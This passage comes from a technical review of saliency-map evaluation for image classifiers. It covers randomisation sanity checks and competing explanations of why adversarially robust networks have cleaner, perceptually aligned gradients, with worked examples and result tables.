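where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. If the two maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero on average and the score is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A method can therefore improve its score by adding noise to its maps, although the noise says nothing about the network. Plain gradients of ReLU networks are already noisy, so some of their apparent sensitivity may come from this.

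A network with random upper layers also still has its trained lower layers. If those layers do not respond to a pixel, nothing above them can, so a faithful map should give that pixel a low score both before and after randomisation. Strongly active features also tend to remain influential. Binder and colleagues assign random weights to two groups of units, where every unit in the strong group is at least $K$ times as active as any unit in the weak group. If the groups are equally large, $K$ is 10 and the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's total exceeds it is at most about 3 per cent.

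Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the logits still correlated with the original ones because much of the signal bypassed that layer. A saliency map that changed completely would therefore have exaggerated the change in the network.

These arguments are good reasons not to treat a lower similarity score as a sign of a more faithful method. Binder and colleagues accept the principle behind the test but recommend using it only to check whether randomisation affects a map at all. A map that is the same for a cat and a dog is still a poor explanation. The features in the lower layers may well be the same for both, but the user wants to know why the network chose one of them.

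### Revised versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Their smooth version adds noise to the image 50 times, averages the resulting maps, and then compares the trained network's average map with the randomised network's. They also randomise the layers from the bottom up, so no trained features remain beneath the random layers.

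Averaging made plain gradients and SmoothGrad look less sensitive to the weights, as one would expect if noise had inflated their apparent sensitivity. The results for guided backpropagation and the positive-only form of relevance propagation barely changed. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18, so this kind of noise accounts for only about a tenth of the gap. But an average of gradients over noisy copies is a SmoothGrad map, so the smooth test no longer evaluates the plain gradient that a user would see.

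Their other version, the efficient test, does not compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores in each map into bins and computes the entropy of the result, $\xi$, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many bins. The result of the test is the relative rise in entropy when all the weights become random,

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ the map for the random network. A random network knows nothing, so Hedström and colleagues expect its map to be more disordered. They compared ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset. No method was consistently the best, and none reached the entropy of a purely random map.

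The efficient test avoids the bias of SSIM, but entropy depends only on how many pixels get each score, not on where those pixels are. If randomisation moved every highlight to a different part of the image without changing the distribution of scores, the test would detect no change. The entropy of a map that is already very noisy also has little room to rise. Neither version clearly measures faithfulness, but the smooth one shows how much noise had influenced the earlier comparisons.

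### What a pass or a failure can establish

If a method gives the same map for every set of weights, the map depends only on the image and the architecture, so it cannot explain anything the network learned. If the map depends on the earlier layers but not the last ones, it may still show which parts of the image the earlier layers respond to, but it can't explain the choice between classes. Either conclusion requires first ruling out other causes of similarity between maps, such as shared black pixels, missing signs, skip connections or a task in which only one object could matter.

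Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. A method that used the weights only to seed a random-number generator, which then coloured the pixels, would pass with a nearly perfect score. Grad-CAM also passes, although Heo and colleagues trained a network to give false Grad-CAM maps. Integrated gradients passes when the signs of the attributions are kept, but Sixt and colleagues point to an experiment in which the method ranked pixels worse than a random order did.

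Researchers still sometimes conclude more from a passed test than it supports. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces HiT, an image classifier that produces its own saliency maps, and applies the original top-down test to them with unsigned rank correlation. The similarity was low, which the paper takes to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The result supports only the weaker claim that the maps change with the weights.

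None of these studies tested robust models, so how their clean gradients would fare has to be inferred. The plain input gradient of a robust model would almost certainly pass the full weight test. Nie and colleagues proved that the plain gradient of a simple random network is close to noise, so the clean outline should vanish once all the weights are random. That would show that the clean look comes from what the model learned, unlike that of guided backpropagation, which changes the backward pass and can produce clean pictures without any training. If the outline survived, the likely cause would be the architecture, as in the one-layer edge detector.

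Partial randomisation would be harder to interpret. If only the top layers were randomised, the trained lower layers of a robust model might preserve some of the outline. A standard model's noisier gradient would then get a lower similarity score, but by the argument of Binder and colleagues, the lower score would not mean that the gradient was more faithful. Using these scores to compare robust and standard models would penalise the robust ones for having less noise.

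Passing the weight test would also not show what the robust model had learned. Its gradient might mark the evidence for the class, or it might only reflect what images of this kind look like. Comparing the maps for two classes in one photograph, as Sixt and colleagues did with the cat and the spaniel, would help to separate these possibilities, and so would the label test. If adversarial training on shuffled labels still produced gradients with a clear outline of the object, the outline could not come from any real connection between the images and their labels. Such a network may be difficult to train, since it would have to memorise an arbitrary label for each image and apply it to every small alteration of that image.

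## Why robust models have clean gradients

Adversarial training only lowers the loss on altered images, so it isn't obvious why robust models have clean gradients. What we can learn about a network from these gradients depends on why they are clean, and researchers have proposed several explanations that partly overlap.

### From adversarial training to random noise

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, plotted the loss gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, and ImageNet photographs grouped into a few broad classes such as dogs and insects. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise. The robust networks' gradients followed edges and other features a person would notice, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping extreme values. Tsipras and colleagues called these experiments "only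 exploratory", and noted that Ross and Doshi-Velez (2018) had made gradients more human-aligned by penalising them during training.

They also altered images to raise the loss, allowing much larger changes than in training. The altered images often looked like members of another class when the network was robust, but like noisy copies of the originals when it was standard. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that adversarially trained face recognition models also have clean gradients, which trace the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face.

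Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested whether adversarial training was necessary. They used randomised smoothing, which makes a robust classifier by averaging a network's outputs over noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

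Here $f$ is a network trained on noisy images and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. Starting from photographs, Kaur and colleagues changed the pixels step by step to raise the score of a chosen class. The results resembled that class, as they did for an adversarially trained network. Whole images generated this way often lacked overall coherence. A solar dish, for example, came out as several overlapping dishes.

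The classifier averages probabilities, but Kaur and colleagues mostly followed the gradient of the average logit, because it gave more convincing pictures. They also built up pictures over 300 steps, which is different evidence from a single gradient that marks the right pixels. Their experiment shows that clean gradients do not require adversarial training, but it does not show that the gradients are faithful.

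Clean gradients also seem to lead to robustness. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness* reports that networks trained directly to have perceptually aligned gradients were more robust than standard ones. However, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues consider it unconfirmed that robust models are closer to human intuition, although much research relies on this idea.

Tsipras and colleagues argue that robust networks have clean gradients because they are trained to be insensitive to tiny changes in pixel values. People are insensitive to these changes too, so the training should make a network more like human vision. This can explain why the specks disappear, but not why an outline remains, because a network that gave the same output for every image would be perfectly robust and its gradient would be zero everywhere. The outline must come from the need to classify images correctly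 while staying insensitive to small changes.

### Training on different evidence

Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial task that shows how these two demands can simplify a gradient. Each example has a label of $+1$ or $-1$ and one strong feature that equals the label 95 per cent of the time. It also has many weak features, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean shifted slightly toward the label.

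Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and the shift is 0.04. A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.04 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99.9 per cent of the time. An attacker who moves every weak feature by 0.08 away from the label reverses the sign of the mean, and a classifier that uses this average is then almost always wrong.

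Tsipras and colleagues proved that a linear classifier given standard training on such data is over 99 per cent accurate on ordinary examples but under 1 per cent accurate under attack. With adversarial training, it is 95 per cent accurate in both cases, the same as the strong feature alone.

The gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights. This gradient has 10,000 tiny, equal entries if the classifier averages the weak features, and a single large entry if it uses only the strong feature. The second gradient is much easier to read, but both are perfectly faithful to their classifiers. If image networks behave the same way, the specks in a standard network's gradient may accurately reflect its use of many weak cues. Robust training would then make the model easier to explain without making the gradient a more faithful explanation.

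### Gradients that point along the image

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, looked for a geometric reason why the gradient should resemble the image. They began with a linear classifier that chooses one class when $w \cdot x$ is positive and the other when it is negative. Its decision boundary, the set of inputs where the answer changes, is $w \cdot x = 0$. The shortest way to the boundary is along the direction of $w$, and each unit of movement in that direction changes $w \cdot x$ by $\|w\|$. The distance is therefore

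$$\rho(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\delta|$$

where $\delta$ is the angle between the image $x$ and the gradient $w$. For a given image, the distance is greatest when the gradient points along the image.

Take a two-pixel image $x = (3, 4)$, whose length is 5. If $w = (1, 0)$, the classifier uses only the first pixel, and the image's distance from the decision boundary is 3. If $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $w \cdot x = 1.8 + 3.2 = 5$ and the distance is 5. No other $w$ gives a larger distance, because the boundary always passes through $(0, 0)$, which is 5 away from the image. The gradient of the most robust classifier, $w$, is therefore a scaled copy of the image.

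The formula holds only when there is no bias term. With a bias $b$, the distance becomes $|w \cdot x + b|/\|w\|$. If $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = 2$, the distance is also 5, although the gradient is still zero for the second pixel. A classifier can therefore become more robust without its gradient looking any more like the image.

For networks, Etmann and colleagues measured alignment as $|x \cdot g|/\|g\|$, where $g$ is the gradient of the predicted class's logit. To get networks of varying robustness, they fine-tuned ResNet50 networks on ImageNet with different penalties on the size of the loss gradient, and trained 16 smaller networks on handwritten digits in a similar way. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median distance to the boundary. On the digits, it rose at first and then levelled off.

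The link was much weaker for individual images. Distance and alignment were highly correlated across digit images within one network, but they were not visibly correlated within any of the ImageNet networks. Etmann and colleagues attribute the difference to how linear the networks are. On ImageNet, stronger penalties made the networks behave more like the linear classifier. On the digits, the bias terms became more important in the most robust networks, which may be why the alignment stopped rising.

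The measure also ignores the sign of $x \cdot g$. In the ImageNet network, the median signed value was about zero, so the gradient pointed away from the image about as often as toward it. Median alignment rose because the signed values spread further from zero in both directions. A negative of an image has the same outlines as the original, so a saliency map of absolute values would look equally clean whether the gradient pointed toward the image or away from it.

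In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to networks whose gradient can differ from image to image. They study classifiers in which, at every training image, each logit's gradient is a multiple of that image. They assume the data are sparse, meaning such a classifier can change its loss on each training image without affecting the others. They prove that, when the slopes and offsets are limited in size, a classifier of this kind achieves the lowest training loss. This classifier is also as robust as possible near each training image, by a measure that treats the network as linear there and limits its offset.

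Walker and colleagues compare such a classifier to a matched filter, a device from radar that detects a signal by comparing it with a stored template. The classifier's gradient would be perfectly faithful as a measure of how the output responds to small changes in the image, but it would reproduce the whole photograph, background included. Alignment between image and gradient therefore isn't enough to show that a network has picked out the part of the image that matters. Real networks only partly fit the theorem. In experiments with handwritten digits, alignment fell as Walker and colleagues added more altered copies of the images to the training set.

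### Gradients and the nearest decision boundary

*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) compares the gradient with the decision boundary rather than with the image. "Normal" in the title means perpendicular to the boundary. In a linear classifier, the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary everywhere. A ReLU network's boundary is made of many flat pieces, and the gradient at an image may be perpendicular to the extension of a piece that ends far from the image, in which case it does not describe the actual boundary near the image.

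This is less likely if the gradient changes slowly. Let $x'$ be the nearest point on the boundary, and suppose that the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance around the image. Wang and colleagues show that

$$\|n - \nabla f(x)\| \le \lambda\,\|x - x'\|$$

where $n$ is the normal vector at $x'$. They also prove that for a network with one layer, smoothing with random noise reduces $\lambda$ in proportion to the strength of the noise.

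They then measured the difference between the gradient at each image and the gradient at the nearest boundary point they could find, using 1,500 ImageNet photographs and ResNet50 networks. The average difference was 8.48 for the standard network and 0.41 for one trained against changes with a total length of up to 3. For networks trained with a limit on the change to each pixel value, it was 2.25 with a limit of 4 brightness levels and 1.61 with a limit of 8. On CIFAR-10, it was 59.9 for a standard network and 1.23 for a robust one.

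These figures probably overstate the improvement in direction. Two vectors of length one can differ by at most 2, so a difference of 59.9 means that Wang and colleagues did not scale the gradients to length one. Part of the fall may reflect smaller gradients in the robust networks. They also compared the gradient of a single logit at the two points, whereas the normal to a boundary between two classes is the gradient of the difference between their logits. They therefore measured how much the logit's gradient changes between the image and the boundary.

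Steadiness still matters for faithfulness, because a steadier gradient also predicts the effect of larger changes to the image. Of the explanations so far, this gives the best reason to think that a robust model's gradient could be more informative, not just better-looking. But this reasoning applies only to the region between the image and the boundary, and removing a dog's ears may be a far larger change.

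Wang and colleagues also compared the gradient maps with boxes that people had drawn around the objects. The share of the plain gradient map inside the box was 47 per cent for the standard network and 60 per cent for the robust one, but a separate measure of the overlap between the box and the positive scores was 0.33 for both. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, such comparisons measure plausibility.

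### Robustness off the data manifold

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, give the most developed account. They propose that robust models have clean gradients because they are less sensitive to changes that leave the data manifold than to changes along it. They call this relative off-manifold robustness. If $u$ is random noise and $u_{\text{off}}$ is the part of it at right angles to the manifold, a model has this property to degree $\rho$ when

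$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u) - f(x))^2\big]} \le \rho$$

A small $\rho$ means that unrealistic changes account for little of the model's total reaction to noise.

They prove that, as the noise shrinks, this ratio approaches the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. This is because a small change $u$ moves the output by about $\nabla f \cdot u$. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the average squared movement is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$ for all the noise and $\sigma^2\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2$ for the off-manifold part.

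The earlier example of two pixels that always match illustrates both sides of the equation. The gradient $(2, 0)$ splits into $(1, 1)$ along the manifold and $(1, -1)$ across it. Each part has a squared length of 2, so half of the gradient's total squared length of 4 lies off the manifold. Noise in both pixels moves the output by $2u_1$, with an average square of $4\sigma^2$. The off-manifold part of the noise moves it by $u_1 - u_2$, with an average square of $2\sigma^2$, which is also half of the total.

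The theorem translates a statement about gradients into one about robustness, but it does not explain why training should produce either. Srinivas and colleagues offer an informal argument for this. Suppose the training objective includes a penalty on the squared length of the gradient. That penalty splits into two parts:

$$\|\nabla f\|^2 = \|\nabla_{\text{on}} f\|^2 + \|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2$$

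The network needs slopes along the manifold to tell realistic images apart, so reducing them raises the classification loss. Training can remove slopes off the manifold without raising the loss, because they aren't needed for this task.

In the two-pixel model, ordinary training ended with weights of 1.2 and 0.8 because of the random starting values, which gives a gradient with a squared length of 2.08. Weights of 1 and 1 produce the same output on every realistic image but reduce the squared length to 2, so even a slight penalty on it favours them. With those weights, the gradient has no off-manifold part.

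The best weights also depend on how the attacker's change is measured. If the total length of the change is at most $\epsilon$, the attacker can move the output by $\epsilon\|w\|$, and weights of 1 and 1 are again the best choice. If the limit applies to each pixel separately, the attacker can move the output by $\epsilon(|w_1| + |w_2|)$, which is $2\epsilon$ for weights of 1 and 1, 1.2 and 0.8, or 2 and 0. A limit on each pixel penalises weights with opposite signs, such as 3 and $-1$, but otherwise it does not determine which pixel ranks higher.

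### The gradient of the best possible classifier

The background is often faint in clean maps, which also needs explaining because a realistic change of background stays on the data manifold. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which carries none. If cats and dogs appear in front of the same range of backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. The signal manifold contains only the realistic variation in the signal.

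They then consider the Bayes-optimal classifier, which knows the true probability of every image within each class and so makes the best possible predictions. The gradient of its log-probability for class $i$ is

$$\nabla_x \log p(i \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid i) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\,\nabla_x \log p(x \mid j)$$

Each term $\nabla_x \log p(x \mid j)$ is the score of class $j$, the direction in which an image's probability under that class rises fastest. At a distractor pixel, every class has the same score, so the terms cancel. Suppose the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1. If a background pixel has a score of 0.7 for both classes, its gradient for "cat" is $0.7 - (0.63 + 0.07) = 0$. If a pixel in the ear has a score of 2 for "cat" and $-1$ for "dog", its gradient is $2 - (1.8 - 0.1) = 0.3$. Srinivas and colleagues conclude that the gradients of a Bayes-optimal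 classifier lie on the signal manifold.

The proof needs a stronger assumption than the definition of a distractor provides, which is only that the distractor is independent of the label. Suppose two pixels can each be positive or negative, and the label is "cat" when their signs match. Each pixel alone is independent of the label, so the definition allows one of them to be a distractor. But the best classifier needs both, and its gradient is nonzero for both. The theorem holds if the distractor adds no information about the label once the signal is known, as with the background in the cat and dog example.

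The formula for the "best possible" classifier is undefined away from realistic images, because all the class probabilities are zero there. Srinivas and colleagues therefore replace the true data with a slightly noisy version that gives every possible image some probability. The classifier's off-manifold slopes then depend partly on the noise they choose.

### Three regimes of robustness

Srinivas and colleagues tested their account by training ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 to many levels of robustness, using adversarial training, noise and gradient penalties. To estimate the data manifold, they trained a network to compress each image to 128 numbers and rebuild it, which gave 128 realistic directions out of 3,072 at each image. They then compared how much the classifier's output changed when they added noise along these directions and when they added noise at right angles to them.

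All the training methods followed a similar pattern as robust training got stronger. Networks with little or no robust training were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. As robustness increased, off-manifold sensitivity fell while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same. With still stronger training, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply.

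They also compared the gradients with the score of the data. They estimated the score with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. If $D(x, \sigma)$ is the model's cleaned version of an image $x$ with noise of strength $\sigma$, the estimated score is

$$\frac{D(x, \sigma) - x}{\sigma^2}$$

which points from the image toward its cleaned version. They measured the resemblance between the gradient and the score with LPIPS, which compares how a separate image network responds to two pictures and tends to agree with human judgements of similarity. The resemblance rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined.

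Srinivas and colleagues divide the results into three regimes. Weakly robust networks are accurate but react strongly to off-manifold noise and have noisy gradients. Bayes-aligned networks are accurate, react less to changes off the manifold than to changes on it, and have the cleanest gradients. Excessively robust networks react too little to realistic changes, so their accuracy and gradient quality decline. On ImageNet, the resemblance also rose with robustness in the networks they tested, but it declined in excessively robust networks that they trained on smaller versions of the images.

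The resemblance to the score is weaker evidence about the classifier than it may seem. In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, Srinivas and colleagues summed the gradients of all the logits. The softmax shift can change that sum without changing any prediction, so the sum doesn't necessarily show what the predictions depend on. They found no qualitative difference when they used the predicted class's logit instead, but the shift can change that gradient too. The match might arise because the logits partly model how probable the image is.

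### The letter A as a distractor

The CIFAR-10 experiments estimate the data manifold, not the signal manifold, so they do not test whether robust models ignore distractors. To test this, Srinivas and colleagues made images with a known distractor. Each contains a handwritten digit and the same letter A, placed at random above or below the digit. The label is the digit, so the letter is the distractor. The design is similar to BlockMNIST but simpler. In both datasets, it is known which part of the image determines the label.

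They added noise to either the digit or the letter and measured how much the output changed. A standard ResNet18 was already more robust to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit. The difference was much larger for an adversarially trained ResNet18, whose gradients were perceptually aligned.

This experiment is better evidence than the resemblance to a diffusion model's score because it measures how the network responds when part of the image changes. It supports the claim that robust training can make a network depend relatively less on irrelevant content. But the letter always has the same shape, which should make it easy to learn to ignore, and the experiment covers only one architecture. The standard network also relied more on the digit than on the letter, so the result does not show that its noisy gradient came from attending to the letter.

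The idea of a distractor may also not apply to ImageNet. Srinivas and colleagues point out that when a dataset has many diverse classes, the background often carries some information about the label. No part of the image is then a pure distractor, so even the best possible classifier may have a gradient that covers the whole image. For such data, their theorem does not predict a map confined to the object.

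### What the theory leaves unproved

Srinivas and colleagues do not rigorously prove that robust training produces off-manifold robustness. Their argument about the gradient penalty assumes that a network can adjust its slopes on and off the manifold separately. They hypothesize that robust models are off-manifold robust with respect to the signal, and that gradients look right to people exactly when they lie on the signal manifold. They also acknowledge that the diffusion model's score is only a rough substitute for the gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier, which nobody can compute for real photographs.

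*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) argues more briefly that robust gradients can be trusted because the adversarial loss depends on them, which prevents arbitrary manipulation. This claim is too strong, because the softmax shift still changes the logit gradients and a fine ripple can still change the gradient of the loss. A ripple of height 0.001 raises the loss on any image by at most 0.001, so it raises the worst loss within the attacker's budget by no more than that. The adversarial objective limits how far the loss can rise within the budget, but the loss can still be steep at a single point.

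Randomised smoothing does limit the slope at each point. A result that Kaur and colleagues include implies that a smoothed probability can change by at most about $0.4/\sigma$ per unit of distance, which is 0.8 when $\sigma = 0.5$. The averaging therefore removes any fine ripples with steep slopes. In adversarially trained networks, the absence of such ripples must come from how training finds its solutions, which none of these theories fully explains.

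A clean gradient at a photograph is also weak evidence of how the network behaves far from photographs. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) studies the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class and compares the set's main directions of variation with those of natural images. The two agreed no better than chance for standard networks and only slightly better for the most robust ones. This is evidence against the idea that robust networks see as people do, but it is consistent with the findings on gradients, which concern small changes to real images.

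### Cleaning the model and cleaning the map

Robust training produces a clean map by changing the model, and the map describes the changed model. SmoothGrad and related methods can produce a similar-looking map without changing the model, but that map describes a smoothed version of the model.

Suppose a model with one input computes $f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(100x)$. At $x = 0$ its slope is 11. Averaging the gradient over random input noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 removes almost all of the ripple, so SmoothGrad gives a slope of 1. Retraining might instead produce $g(x) = x$, whose plain gradient is also 1. If the input rises from 0 to 0.01, the output of $g$ rises by exactly 0.01, as its gradient predicts. The original model's output rises by 0.094, more than nine times what the SmoothGrad value predicts. The SmoothGrad value is more accurate for larger changes. If the input rises from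 0 to 1, the original model's output rises by about 0.95, close to the 1 that SmoothGrad predicts and far from the 11 that the plain gradient predicts.

Randomised smoothing uses the same averaging as SmoothGrad, but applies it to the predictions too. The smoothed function is then the classifier that makes the decision, so its gradient is the exact slope of that classifier. The same calculation can therefore give a faithful local explanation of the smoothed model but an approximate explanation of the original network.

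*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* tries to measure what smoothing the map costs. It defines the explanation gap between a network $f$ and the stand-in $\tilde f$ that a method explains as

$$\int \|\nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde f(x)\|^2\,dx$$

The plain gradient has no stand-in, so its gap is zero. For most other methods, nobody can write down the stand-in, so the paper estimates the gap indirectly. It breaks each map into coarse and fine patterns and computes their average spatial frequency, which is high when the map is grainy. The estimated gap is the difference between the plain gradient's average frequency and that of the method's map.

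The paper also makes the model's own gradients cleaner by training networks with softplus units instead of ReLUs. Dombrowski and colleagues, by contrast, substituted softplus only when they computed the saliency maps. The table compares a ReLU network with a softplus network on a small subset of ImageNet. Values are averaged over about 1,000 images and given in the paper's own units, and lower frequencies mean smoother maps.

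| Method | ReLU network, frequency | ReLU network, gap | Softplus network, frequency | Softplus network, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

The plain gradient of the softplus network was smoother than the SmoothGrad map of the ReLU network and had no gap, so SmoothGrad had little left to remove. Changing the activation function was enough, so a model can have smoother gradients without adversarial training. The paper argues that the grain in a ReLU network's gradient reflects real, sharp changes in the network's output, but its proof relies on a theory of very wide networks that may not describe ordinary ones well.

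The estimated gap is a poor measure of faithfulness on its own. It compares how grainy two maps are, not which parts of the image they highlight, so two maps that highlight entirely different objects could have a gap of zero. Integrated gradients have a gap of only 0.007 on the ReLU network, although they measure something different from the plain gradient and can rank the pixels very differently. A large gap is more informative, since it shows that the method has removed or added detail.

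A robust model's cleaner gradients are useful to someone choosing which model to deploy, but they don't help explain a decision that a standard model has already made, because the robust model may have produced a different output. In the comparison by Bansal and colleagues, the robust ResNet-50 was about 19 percentage points less accurate than the standard one, so the two must have given different answers on at least about 19% of the images.

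## Whether clean gradients describe the classifier or the data

Robust models have gradients that resemble the score of the data, but this resemblance can be a reason to doubt the gradients as explanations. A map that shows what a class looks like will contain the object's outline whether or not the network used that outline to classify the image. Srinivas and Fleuret raised this possibility by treating the classifier as a model of the images themselves.

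### Logits as a model of the data

A softmax classifier gives each label a probability for a given image. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that the same logits also define a probability density over images and labels together:

$$p_\theta(x, y=i) = \frac{\exp(z_i(x))}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the total equal to one. Dividing by the sum over all classes cancels $Z$ and gives back the softmax. If all classes are equally common, $\log p_\theta(x \mid i)$ is the logit $z_i(x)$ plus a constant, so the gradient of the logit is the score of this implicit density model.

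Ordinary training does not ensure that the implicit density is correct. Suppose an ear pixel $x_1$ averages 1 in cat photographs and $-1$ in dog photographs, while a background pixel $x_2$ averages 0 in both. Within each class, the pixels are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One network has the logits $x_1$ for "cat" and $-x_1$ for "dog". Another uses the true log-densities, leaving out constants: $-\tfrac12(x_1-1)^2 - \tfrac12x_2^2$ for "cat" and $-\tfrac12(x_1+1)^2 - \tfrac12x_2^2$ for "dog". The difference between the logits is $2x_1$ in both, so the networks make identical predictions.

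At the image $(0.5, 3)$, the gradient of the "cat" logit is $(1, 0)$ in the first network and $(0.5, -3)$ in the second. The second map gives most of the weight to the background because a background value of 3 is unusual in a photograph of either animal, even though the background has no effect on either network's prediction. The two networks again differ by a softmax shift, but here the added function describes the data.

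Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesise that gradients look structured when the implicit density happens to be close to the true one. If so, a clean logit gradient might mainly reflect how typical the image is of its class.

### Changing the implicit density

To test the hypothesis, they trained networks to have better or worse implicit densities. Their tool was score matching, which brings a model's score closer to the data's by minimising

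$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla_x^2 z_i(x)\big) + \tfrac12\|\nabla_x z_i(x)\|^2\right]$$

over real images $x$ with their correct labels $i$. The first term adds up the curvature of the logit in every direction, and the second penalises steep slopes. Suppose real inputs follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 and the logit is $-ax^2/2$. The objective is then $-a + a^2/2$, which is lowest at $a = 1$, the value for the true bell curve. The trainer never needs to know the data's score.

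The exact curvature takes a lot of computation, so Srinivas and Fleuret estimated it by adding noise to each image and measuring the change in the logit. They also penalised very large curvatures, because otherwise a network can lower the objective without limit by putting an ever sharper peak at each training image.

The experiment compared four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first had ordinary training, the second had score matching, and the third had "anti-score-matching", which rewards the wrong kind of curvature up to a threshold. The fourth had only a penalty on the squared length of the logit gradient.

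The test of the implicit densities started with random images and adjusted them along the gradient to increase a chosen logit. A separately trained classifier then classified the resulting images. The share it assigned to the chosen logit's class is called the GAN-test score, after GANs, a type of image generator.

| Training | Accuracy on test images (%) | GAN-test score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01 | 59.47 |
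| Score matching | 72.20 | 72.75 |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87 | 16.40 |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60 | 80.07 |

The gradients of the score-matched and gradient-penalty networks also looked cleaner than the baseline's, and those of the anti-score-matched network looked noisiest. The anti-score-matched network was more accurate than the score-matched one, so how clean a map looks depends on something other than the network's accuracy.

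The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. Srinivas and Fleuret also tried 20 combinations of settings for score matching. Among the networks with accuracies between 75 and 77 per cent, GAN-test scores ranged from 64 to 86 per cent, so the gap between score matching and the gradient penalty could easily come from the choice of settings. One score-matched network scored only 41 per cent, well below the baseline. The fall to 16 per cent under anti-score-matching is harder to explain this way.

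The baseline network also assigned higher density to noisy images than to real photographs, so its implicit density was badly wrong in at least one respect. This makes it less likely that a good implicit density explains the structure in ordinary gradients. That explanation is more plausible for regularised networks. Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that adversarial training has similar effects to score matching, but they did not test this.

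### Explaining one network with another network's gradient

Srinivas and Fleuret next tested how well the gradients identified unimportant pixels. They replaced the lowest-scoring pixels with the image's mean value and measured the network's accuracy, which should stay high if the ranking is good. They measured accuracy instead of the logit because a change in the logit is also a change in the implicit log-density and may not affect the prediction.

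When each network was tested with its own gradients, the score-matched and gradient-penalty networks did best and the anti-score-matched network did worst. But the regularised networks might simply tolerate altered pixels better, so Srinivas and Fleuret repeated the test on the baseline network alone, ranking the pixels by the gradients of each of the four networks. The gradients of the score-matched and gradient-penalty networks predicted the baseline's behaviour better than the baseline's own gradients did. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10.

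They take this as evidence that score matching makes gradients more explanatory. But the result also casts doubt on whether a clean map describes the network it came from. The score-matched network's gradient does not depend on the baseline's weights, so it can predict the baseline's behaviour only through what the two networks share, such as their architecture and training photographs. If this is enough to beat the baseline's own gradient, it may also explain much of the score-matched gradient's success on its own network. That success would then not show that the map captures anything particular to that network.

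The most likely explanation is that the networks use the same evidence. Two accurate networks probably both need the fox's pixels to classify an image as "fox", so a map that marks the fox will work fairly well for either. The baseline's own gradient can do worse because it describes the effect of tiny changes, while the test makes large ones. Suppose the baseline computes $x_1 + 0.1\sin(100x_2)$ and a smoother network computes $x_1$. At $(0, 0)$, the baseline's gradient is $(1, 10)$, which ranks the second input first. But raising the first input by 1 changes the baseline's output by 1, while raising the second by 1 changes it by about 0.05. The smoother network's gradient, $(1, 0)$, gives the correct ranking for these changes.

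The arrangement of the pixels could also contribute. If a noisy map's lowest scores are scattered across the picture, replacing those pixels puts specks on the fox as well as the background. A cleaner map may have its lowest scores in blocks of background, which can be replaced with little effect on the network's prediction. A drawing of the fox's outline might then do just as well, although it contains no information about any network. Adding the drawing to the comparison would show how much of the cleaner map's advantage comes from marking the object.

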